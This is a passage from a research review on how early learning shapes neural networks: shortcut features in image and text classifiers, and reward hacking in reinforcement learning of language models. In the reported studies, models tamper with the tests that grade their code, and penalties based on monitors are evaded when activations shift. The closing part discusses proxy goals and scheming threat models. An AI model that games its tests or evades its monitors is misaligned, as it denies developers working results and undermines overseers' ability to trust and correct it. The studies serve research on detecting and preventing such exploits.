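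Of 99 simple networks, 46 did the same. Each input passed through a weight and a gate, and a penalty kept the gates small unless they were useful. The networks learned about colour very slowly while its weight and gate were both near zero, as at the saddle in the two-layer illustration of gradient starvation. Random noise in the updates helped some networks leave this slow phase. But colour was never predictive for the control group in the human experiment, so the experiment didn't measure how quickly people would have noticed colour without an established strategy.

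*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes a classic experiment with water jugs. People first solved five problems with the same method, then got a similar-looking problem that needed a different, easy method. Many of them said it could not be solved, while people who had not done the first five problems solved it easily. In this experiment, a familiar solution blocked a better one, at least for as long as people kept trying.

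### When early learning leaves a lasting mark

In these experiments, networks quickly lost an early strategy when later data favoured a different one and the network could still change a lot. Early learning lasted when the later data didn't favour a change, as with fully formed recall, or when something limited the network's ability to change.

One such limit is the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. In an experiment on critical periods, networks first trained on blurred photographs never became as accurate as networks trained on clear ones from the beginning, even after long training on clear photographs. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced this with a learning rate that fell by 3% after each pass through the data. After 140 passes, the rate is only 1.4% of its starting value, so a network that switches to clear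 photographs then can barely change. Much of the critical period came from this schedule, since resetting the learning rate at the switch almost closed the accuracy gap. The same reset completely removed the harm from starting with a small subset of the photographs.

Early learning can also interfere with later learning when a network lacks spare capacity. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained networks first on images with random labels and then on images with mostly correct labels. Small networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had correct labels from the start, even though they had lost most of what they had memorized. The difference nearly vanished in wide networks. The small networks reused more of the neurons that had been most active in the first stage, which suggests that wide networks can build a new solution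 alongside the old one.

Harwani and Zheng found a similar effect in language models with 100 million to a billion parameters. Models that trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, and mostly on English for the second, predicted English less well than models that had English in both halves. Mixing some English into the first half reduced the gap. But the comparison models also saw far more English in total, so these runs don't isolate the effect of order. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for the models to converge, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

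Early learning can also leave lasting traces without harming later learning. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. In a model switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell within 4,000 updates to the level of guessing without the audio. Its final accuracy on French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French. Traces of the first language remained, mostly in the lowest four of 12 layers, and across the experiments the models relearned that language 14% faster than models never trained on it learned it. The advantage disappeared when Plantinga and colleagues replaced the lowest layers. They suggest that low layers resist change because all the layers above depend on them. The traces resemble those in people adopted abroad as children, who relearn the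 sounds of a forgotten first language unusually fast.

Capacity and learning rate don't explain every case. Yang's networks made large errors after the aid was removed, and the BERT models had a clear grammatical deficit, but neither recovered with further training. As with the first node in the path-star task, a large error doesn't lead to learning if no small change to the network reduces it. More of the same data is unlikely to help in such cases, but a gradual transition can.

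In language models, data from late in training sometimes have the strongest influence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that synthetic text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems changed models' rates of misaligned behaviour most when it was added near the end of training, in the last 9% or the final 1%, before any instruction tuning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the best time to start these interventions depends on the goal. Starting early made models easier to steer towards safe answers, while starting later could make their safety more robust in ordinary use and after further training on harmless data.

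## Image and text classifiers: is the better feature missing, or learned and ignored?

A classifier that follows a shortcut may still have learned the core feature, and its accuracy on counterexamples can't settle the question.

Most classifiers end with a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and $w$ is the list of weights on them. Suppose $\phi(x)$ has just two entries, the shortcut $s$ and the core feature $c$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and $w = (3, 1)$. The sign of $f$ then always matches $s$, so the network gets every counterexample wrong. Changing the weights to $(0, 1)$ would make it right on every input. This network represents the core feature, but its decisions don't depend on it.

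Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing that feature in the input and checking whether the decision changes. To test whether the network represents the feature, they freeze the network and train a new linear classifier to predict the feature from $\phi(x)$. This is called decoding.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to classify it. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images left the networks' outputs almost unchanged, while shuffling the digits made their predictions useless. Yet one of these networks, when trained on the vehicles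 alone, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

The result was starker on synthetic data, where each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number separated the two classes with a single threshold. Each of the others also separated them perfectly, but required several thresholds because the classes alternated in bands. The networks used only the single-threshold number, and a wide network still did so when there were 249 banded numbers. When the single-threshold number was removed, networks trained on the same amount of data reached 100% accuracy using the banded ones.

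In these data sets, the simple feature predicted every label correctly. Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that was only 95% predictive, alongside banded features that were still perfectly predictive. The networks again ignored the bands and scored about 95% on test data, compared with 100% when trained without the simple feature. With the simple feature, their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had probably memorized most of the training examples that this feature got wrong.

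### Suppression in the representation

All of these tests measured which features a network uses. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) also measured which features a network represents, using images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. Even in untrained networks, a linear classifier could decode all three features from the upper layers with above-chance accuracy. Colour was the easiest to decode and texture the hardest.

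They then trained networks on images in which shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. Colour became almost perfectly readable, but in some layers of one network, shape became less readable than before training. Training can therefore weaken the representation of a feature that predicts the label on every example.

Networks can also rely on an easy feature over a harder one that predicts the label more reliably. In another experiment, each input had 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard feature that required computing an XOR. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. Networks relied on it when the easy feature was useless, but relied more on the easy feature once it matched the label in 80% of the examples.

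As the networks stopped using the hard feature, it also became difficult to decode, even with a nonlinear classifier. The individual input bits could still be decoded with about 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept information about the bits that make up the feature but not about their combination. The networks were trained on only 256 examples, which may have made them especially likely to lose the hard feature.

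Easy material can compete with hard material even when there is no shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, merged an easy image task (flowers or aquatic mammals) with a hard one (medium-sized mammals or carnivores), using equal amounts of data. The accuracy gap between the two tasks was wider when one network was trained on both than when a separate network was trained on each. The merged task is also harder to learn overall, which could account for some of the increase in the gap.

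### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separated two reasons a network might prefer a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right label (r for a shortcut). Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature. They raised availability by making a feature's values larger and lowered it by passing the feature through layers of a random network.

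Neither feature predicted the label perfectly in these data, so even the best possible classifier would give the shortcut some weight. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When the core feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut was 85% predictive but 64 times as large, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in networks without nonlinear units.

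Their theory for very wide two-layer networks gives a criterion. Let $a_i$ be the scale of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ measure how far apart it holds the two classes, relative to its noise. A network with ReLU units is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

Predictivities of 85% and 90% correspond to values of $\mu$ of about 1.04 and 1.28. By this criterion, the weaker feature is preferred once it is about 1.24 times as large as the stronger one. The theory uses several approximations and predicts which feature is preferred, but not how strongly.

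The same pattern appears in the Waterbirds data set, where networks must classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds as landbirds or waterbirds. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on birds with the wrong background. Availability and predictivity may be hard to separate in practice, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label.

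### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, a new last layer should be enough to recover it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on four benchmarks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained each network normally, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer to a small held-out set in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common.

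The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut. Group DRO is an established method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group.

| Benchmark | Core feature | Shortcut | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
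| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new last layer can only reweight the features that the frozen layers compute, so those layers must already have contained much of the information about the core feature. The gain came with a drop in average accuracy of about four percentage points on Waterbirds and CelebA.

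Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO produces better features. On Waterbirds it scored 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training in their runs. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the group DRO network scored 90.0% and the ordinary one 91.1%. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved how the last layer weighted the features. In the Boolean tasks of *Complexity Matters*, where the shortcut and the core feature occupy separate groups of neurons, retraining the last layer worked by shrinking the weights on the shortcut's group.

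Kirichenko and colleagues also ran something close to a removal experiment. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training, then tested the networks on normal images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Background in training | Worst group, normal images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
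| Always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The shortcut made the networks' answers on normal images much worse but barely reduced their ability to recognize birds, even when the training data contained no counterexamples.

The new last layer still needs counterexamples. Earlier work had found that retraining it could help even when the held-out data was as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no gain over ordinary training in that case. The improvements came mainly from better group balance in the held-out data, which some methods introduce indirectly by giving more weight to examples the network gets wrong.

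Reweighting also has limits. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that on medical data, reweighting could help the worst group but left networks susceptible to shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When an object's shape matched one class and its texture another, the network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The preference for texture therefore lies partly in the earlier layers.

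### What pretraining supplies

The networks in the benchmark table had all trained on other data first, the image networks on ImageNet and the text networks on books and Wikipedia. They may have learned the core feature from that data. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues compared three kinds of network, each with a new last layer fitted to balanced data.

| Training of the earlier layers | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
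|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretraining only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the ability to recognize birds came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues found the same with a larger network, which scored 94.0% when its earlier layers were not trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they were. Its pretraining data included many of the same kinds of bird. These high scores therefore don't show that a network can learn to recognize birds while a background shortcut is available.

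CelebA provides better evidence than Waterbirds. Replacing the last layer of a network trained from random weights raised its score on the worst group from 39.8% to 85.0%, so the network had learned about hair colour despite the gender shortcut. The low score on Waterbirds without pretraining is ambiguous because the data set has only about 4,800 training images, which may be too few to learn about birds whatever the background. Training from scratch on images with uninformative backgrounds would test this.

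Kirichenko and colleagues varied r more finely, using coloured digits and a small network without pretraining. Each of the five classes contained two digits and had a usual colour. Without a colour shortcut, the network scored 94.5% on its worst group.

| Shortcut strength r | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
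| 0.995 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Up to r = 0.95, the representation was nearly as good as without the shortcut, although the networks' answers were much worse. The representation got worse only when counterexamples were very rare or absent. These networks trained for just five passes through the data, so some of that decline could be a delay that longer training would remove.

High decoding accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature, because features it learned for the shortcut may also help predict the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half held the core feature. They trained control networks on the top halves alone, then fitted a new last layer to predict the core feature. The controls scored 92.5% at telling sevens from nines, 92.1%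 at telling coats from dresses, and 61.4% at telling cars from trucks.

When the shortcut was perfect, networks trained on the joined images reached 99% on sevens and nines, so they had learned something about those digits. On clothes and vehicles they did about as well as the controls, so there is no sign that they had learned the core feature. When the shortcut was right 95% or 99% of the time, networks represented the core feature well in all three tasks. The car-and-truck result of Shah and colleagues therefore seems to be a real failure to learn, but it depends on the training data having no counterexamples to the shortcut.

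Pretraining might also make a model more likely to learn a shortcut during later training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers a language model fine-tuned on code with hidden flaws. The model can already write code, so the coding task should produce only moderate gradients. A persona that hides malicious behaviour is unexpected in that setting, so it should produce larger ones. The paper assumes this difference and doesn't measure it. If the assumption holds, a model could adopt the shortcut quickly even if it already knew the core feature.

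### Perfect shortcuts and pretrained networks

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in whether the shortcut is right on every training example and whether the network is pretrained.

| | Random starting weights | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect shortcut** | The output follows the shortcut. The network may not learn the core feature, especially if it is much harder (cars and trucks). | The output leans heavily on the shortcut, but the core feature remains readable (Waterbirds with matching backgrounds). |
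| **Imperfect shortcut** | The network often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight (CelebA, coloured digits). Hard features in some synthetic tasks are exceptions. | The core feature is present but has too little weight (Waterbirds, CelebA). |

The best evidence that a shortcut blocks a network from learning a better feature comes from networks trained from scratch on data with no counterexamples to the shortcut. The exceptions on synthetic data show that a few counterexamples are not always enough to prevent this, perhaps because a network can memorize them.

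Pretrained networks provide little evidence about delay, since they may have learned the core feature before they were trained on data with the shortcut. In networks trained from scratch, decoding the feature only at the end of training would miss delays like those in the Boolean tasks.

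## Reinforcement learning when the reward can be had without doing the task

In the earlier experiments, the training examples rarely depended on what the network had learned, so counterexamples to a shortcut kept appearing even after the network relied on it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model can learn only from behaviour it samples.

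If a reward function has a loophole, a model can get the reward without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that grade a program. This is called reward hacking. The exploit earns the same score as an honest solution. If the model comes to use only the exploit, it stops producing honest solutions, which are the data it would have learned the target algorithm from.

### How a rare exploit takes over

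Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified case in which the possible outputs have nothing in common. The logit of an output then grows at the rate

$$p\,(R-\bar R),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model produces the output, $R$ is its reward and $\bar R$ is the average reward over everything the model does.

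Suppose that 90% of a model's attempts are honest, 2% use an exploit that always earns a reward of 1, and the other 8% earn nothing. The table shows the update for two success rates among the honest attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Update if 5% of honest attempts succeed | Update if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.90 | −0.014 | +0.027 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | +0.019 | +0.011 |
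| Anything else | 0.08 | −0.005 | −0.038 |

When honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, the average reward across all attempts is 0.065. Honest attempts produce more than two thirds of the total reward, but each earns only 0.05 on average, which is below the overall average, so training makes them less likely. When they succeed 50% of the time, the overall average is 0.47, and honest attempts grow faster than the exploit.

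In this illustration, honest attempts become less common whenever their success rate is below the exploit's share of all other behaviour, here 0.02/0.10, or 20%. That threshold rises as the unrewarded behaviour becomes rarer. If honest success stayed at 50%, honest attempts would eventually decline too, so starting above the threshold only delays the decline. A real model can become more reliable during that delay if it has some successes to learn from, because it also learns what distinguishes them from its failures, which the illustration leaves out.

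Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt in a group receives the same reward, the differences are all zero and the group provides no gradient. This happens when every attempt at a hard problem fails or when every attempt uses the exploit. Suppose that 99% of attempts are exploits and that 5% of the remaining, honest attempts succeed. Then only about one in eight batches of 256 attempts contains an honest success, and that success receives no more reward than an exploit.

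Older theory shows that sampling can turn a delay into a block. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that when update rules react too quickly, a model can keep sampling one inferior action and never try the others again. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) attributes this premature commitment to the model learning from actions it sampled itself, and suggests sampling from a separate policy that gives every action a sufficient chance. Even when the model can escape, it can need a very large amount of experience to do so, according to *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021). These results concern actions that earn less than the best one. An exploit that earns the full reward is harder to unlearn, because switching to another action would not increase the reward.

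### Partial credit as a trap

A mediocre solution can also stall learning when the reward has no loophole. Shang and colleagues compared two ways of training a model that rarely produces the best output and often produces a mediocre one. The mediocre output earned its true, middling reward in the first case and the lowest possible reward in the second. If the best output starts with a small enough probability $p_0$, training takes at least on the order of $p_0^{-14/13}$ in the first case and at most on the order of $p_0^{-1}$ in the second. The guaranteed ratio between the two, on the order of $p_0^{-1/13}$, grows without limit as $p_0$ shrinks, but very slowly.

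The theorem assumes exact gradients and outputs with nothing in common. When the mediocre and best outputs have similar features, the mediocre one need not hinder learning the best one. When their features point in opposing directions, the delay is longer, and the model may never reach the best output. This matches the toy tasks, where a shortcut was more likely to help if it shared inputs or intermediate results with the target.

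Shang and colleagues then trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One version of the reward gave half credit for each instruction, and the other gave credit only when the model followed both. If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. If the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. Exceptions included cases where the model quickly learned two instructions of unequal difficulty with half credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

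### Failed exploit, retreat and return

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed how an exploit develops in two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The models wrote programs to solve medium and hard problems from the website LeetCode. They earned 0.5 for a program that compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang left the test code open to changes by the model, but no prompt encouraged the models to change it. Training went through the same three phases in both models and with all five random seeds:

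1. **Failed exploit (steps 0 to 10):** The models often replaced the tests from the very first step, but their own programs usually failed the replacements too, so they earned little.
2. **Retreat (steps 10 to 25):** The models turned to honest solving, but they rarely succeeded because the problems were hard for them.
3. **Successful exploit (from step 25):** The models returned to tampering with the tests, now in a way that worked, and this came to dominate training.

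Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to the exploit because they earned little reward without it. To test this, they first used easy and medium problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these without the exploit, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it. They then capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to the exploit.

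The cap is the stronger test because it only reduces how much the model learns from its successes, whereas easier problems change what it has to learn. Both results agree with the illustration, in which a low honest success rate is enough to make a rare exploit more common.

The first phase also shows that an exploit can require learning. Wu and Tang suggest that solving tasks honestly during the retreat taught the models what a passing program looks like, which made the later exploit more effective. They did not test this by preventing the models from practicing honest solutions.

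### Predicting when the exploit takes over

In the 325 training runs in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), how often a model used an exploit at the start did not determine when the exploit took over. But the paper also cites work by the AI company Prime Intellect as evidence that this initial frequency helps predict the timing. Prime Intellect studied exploits under controlled conditions by planting a harmless one, a reward for using a particular word.

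One study trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems and defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits. A model with a higher initial rate of exploits could reach that point much later than one with a lower rate. For the same starting model, the onset also depended on the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems, and it varied even between runs with identical set-ups.

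Two of these effects fit the earlier reasoning about sampling and scarcity:

- **More attempts per problem could bring the exploit forward.** A rare exploit has to appear before training can reinforce it. If it makes up 2% of attempts, a group of 16 contains it 28% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 73% of the time.
- **Putting easy problems first also brought it forward**, although an easy-to-hard order had helped people and networks learn a rule with exceptions. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where honest successes are rare and compete only weakly with the exploit.

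Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that predicts the onset without training the model. For each problem, it tracks the probability that an attempt is correct, an exploit or something else, and updates these probabilities after each simulated batch. Exploiting one problem can make exploits more likely on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for the larger model under eight set-ups. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same set-up.

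The researchers also used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training runs, these orders delayed the exploit's onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four baseline orders. Honest accuracy before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. But one baseline put easy problems first and another put exploit-prone problems first, so the comparison may overstate the gain over a random order.

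The initial frequency of a behaviour is also a poor predictor of whether it will spread. In a second set of runs, the loophole was that a program needed to pass only the examples shown in the problem. Faulty general solutions that passed the examples were fairly common at first. Programs written just to reproduce the example answers were much rarer at first but eventually dominated.

### Training with and without the loophole

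Wu and Tang also removed the loophole by training both models without access to the test code. They then tested all the models on new LeetCode problems where tampering was impossible. Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of them after training without the loophole and 1.2% after training with it. For Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding figures were 6.8% and 1.9%. The exploit therefore prevented most of the success at solving problems without tampering that the same 200 training steps otherwise produced.

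As with the image classifiers, a low score doesn't prove that the skill is missing. Phi-4-mini could still write correct programs after training with the loophole. It solved 57.3% of the problems in HumanEval, another programming test, compared with 68.2% after training without the loophole. On LeetCode, it may have been writing answers designed for a test it could change, without seriously trying to solve the problem.

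In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an exploit seems to have barely held back honest learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a similar loophole. The model's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, even though 49.8% of its answers combined a wrong solution with the exploit. These were nearly all of the answers with wrong solutions. A training method that almost eliminated the exploit gave about the same accuracy, 44.2%.

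This model could already solve over a third of the problems before training, so it could earn plenty of reward honestly. That could explain part of the difference, but not all of it. When Wu and Tang trained Qwen3-4B in their own set-up, it used the exploit 79.0% of the time and solved 11.5% of the problems honestly, compared with 20.1% when they penalized the exploit. The two experiments differ in their rewards, prompts and training settings, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

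### Closing the loophole partway through

If the exploit only replaces solving the task, closing the loophole should let the model resume learning to solve it. The evidence on this is limited. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the most direct test. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 14-billion-parameter programming model, using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes.

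In this experiment, the model first learned to solve the tasks honestly. Its score on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, and sustained exploitation began only around step 164. With further training, the score fell to 12%, while the model used an exploit in about 65% of its attempts. An exploit can thus displace a better solution that the model has already learned.

At about step 180, when 40% of attempts were exploits, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them with different rewards. They switched one copy to the complete tests, and its exploits fell to 6% of attempts within 20 steps and later to 3%. Its share of fully honest solutions recovered towards 49%, about its earlier peak. It is unknown whether that share would have gone higher if the model had never learned the exploits.

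The switch also came while the model was still making many other kinds of attempt. Recovery could be much harder once the model uses the exploit almost every time. If 99.9% of attempts use an exploit that no longer earns a high reward, then in about 98% of groups of 16, every attempt uses it and gets the same low reward, so GRPO learns nothing from those groups. No experiment here closes the loophole that late.

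The model also retained what it had learned about the exploit. Beigi and colleagues trained it on the complete tests for 80 steps, then restored the original reward. Sustained exploitation returned within 22 steps, though it had first taken 164 steps to develop. When they questioned the model about a fixed set of exploits, it could still usually explain why each program was wrong and why the incomplete tests would accept it. This ability barely declined during training on the complete tests.

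Closing some loopholes mostly shifted the model's exploits to those left open. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the third accounted for 85% to 91% of the remaining exploits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar result for models that exploit simulated rules and institutions. Repeated patches did not end the exploitation unless they repaired the reward function, because many targeted the visible wording of an exploit and left its mechanism in place.

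Whether a model uses an exploit can also depend on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with a prompt that described a loophole came to use it in nearly every attempt, but they almost stopped when the test prompt left out the description. The exploit had therefore not replaced their ordinary behaviour everywhere, although this doesn't show that training had improved their ability to solve the task without the loophole.

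### Penalties and projections during training

Designers who can't close a loophole can try to make the exploit less rewarding. In the illustration with 5% honest success, a penalty that cancels the exploit's reward changes the update on honest attempts from −0.014 to about +0.005 and the update on the exploit from +0.019 to about −0.001. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares penalties with screening, which excludes from the update every attempt that a monitor flags. In the illustration, screening would make the update on honest attempts about +0.004. Screening removes the exploit's reward but doesn't actively discourage the exploit, and it leaves fewer attempts to learn from.

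Wu and Tang based their penalty on the model's internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences about situations outside programming, where one sentence in each pair described taking an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference in activations between the two gave a "shortcut" direction. Each attempt then received a score $z$ for how far its activations pointed in that direction compared with the rest of its group. If $z$ was positive, the reward $R$ became

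$$R' = R\,\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr).$$

For positive $z$, $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so a flagged attempt keeps up to half of its reward when $\alpha = 1$, while any positive reward becomes negative when $\alpha = 2$. This probably explains why the exploit rate in Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% to 24.9% between these two settings and then levelled off. The table compares this penalty with removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model generates its attempts, and with penalizing attempts that a separate language model judges to be exploits.

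| Training with the loophole | Phi-4-mini: exploit rate | Phi-4-mini: solved honestly | Llama-3.2-3B: exploit rate | Llama-3.2-3B: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from activations | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

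In both models, honest performance rose as the exploit rate fell. With the activation penalty, it came within about three percentage points of its level without a loophole. Since the tasks and training length were the same, this supports the view that the exploit had been holding back honest learning.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how it enters training. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares using monitors to lower the reward of suspicious attempts with putting the monitors' scores directly into the loss. Lowering the reward kept exploits near zero with all three random seeds and improved honest test results. Most of the direct penalties worked at first but failed with longer training. By step 720, none of the monitors in the direct-penalty runs flagged known exploits at its original threshold. This is probably because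 a direct penalty can lower a monitor's score by changing the activations the monitor reads, without changing what the model does.

A different approach restricts how the weights can change. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter model for a few steps on clean mathematics examples. They extracted the main directions of the resulting weight changes, then allowed reinforcement learning to change the weights only along those directions. The table shows the model's reward when the loophole was unavailable.

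| Training | Highest value | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Restricted to 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted to 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

With ordinary training, the model was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps, whereas with training restricted to one direction, it had not reached that point after 400. The restriction mainly preserved honest performance, since the peak was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. This is a preliminary result from one model, and the method requires clean examples that the ordinary runs did not use.

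Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the exploit by restricting the model's behaviour instead of its weights. During reinforcement learning, they added a loss term that keeps the model's answers under its default prompt close to those it gave before training. Exploits fell from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2% under all four test prompts. A standard penalty on changes under the training prompt also eliminated the exploit, but it raised accuracy under that prompt only from 38.0% to 40.7%, while the new method raised it to 44.2%. A strong enough restriction can therefore prevent an exploit by preventing most learning, so a low exploit rate is informative only alongside a measure of how well the model does the actual task.

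## Training intended behaviour when a cheap proxy is available

Penalties and restrictions can hold back an exploit that designers know about. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as their designers intend, also worry about partial solutions that nobody has noticed. They call such a solution a proxy when it is a behaviour or goal that usually leads to the same actions as the intended one. For example, a model might learn to write answers that look right to a human rater instead of answers that are right. The worry rests on an argument with four steps:

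1. The model learns the proxy before it learns the intended behaviour.
2. The proxy earns nearly full reward.
3. Little error remains, so training pushes only weakly towards the intended behaviour.
4. The final model therefore keeps the proxy, and follows it even where it conflicts with what the designers wanted.

The argument assumes a good deal of path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, are mostly agnostic about how much to expect, but they list reasons to expect a lot. A feature that the model learns early can "screen off" the need for another that does the same job, or remove the gradient that would have built it. A feature with many steps is also hard to build if no single step is useful alone, as in the path-star task. There are also reasons to expect little path dependence. A late, sudden change like grokking could wipe out early circuits,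 and training may often find a path from one solution to a very different one without the loss rising much.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers proxies that are goals, which a model might acquire early in training just because pursuing them works well enough. Carlsmith's main concern is scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation.

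### How well the argument holds up

Networks that start from random weights usually learn simple rules first. But a pretrained language model may already be able to do the intended task, and then it can learn the proxy second, as the programming model of Beigi and colleagues did. So a model can end up relying on a proxy even if it learned the intended behaviour first.

A proxy in a language model can also be more complex than a crude rule. According to *Why do models task game*, how often DeepSeek v4 Pro games its tasks depends on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and partial credit. A network that checks the parity of the largest integer has no such beliefs, which is one reason for caution about applying the toy results to language models.

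A proxy can get nearly full reward for two reasons. The first is that the reward is correct, but the training data contain few cases in which the proxy fails. In the earlier illustration of gradient starvation, a proxy that is right on 99.9% of examples leaves only 0.4% of the initial signal for the intended behaviour, and in the two-layer version the plateau lasts about 250 times as long as with a useless proxy. The second is that the reward itself is wrong. If raters reward whatever looks right to them, the proxy never loses reward, so more training on the same reward can't correct it.

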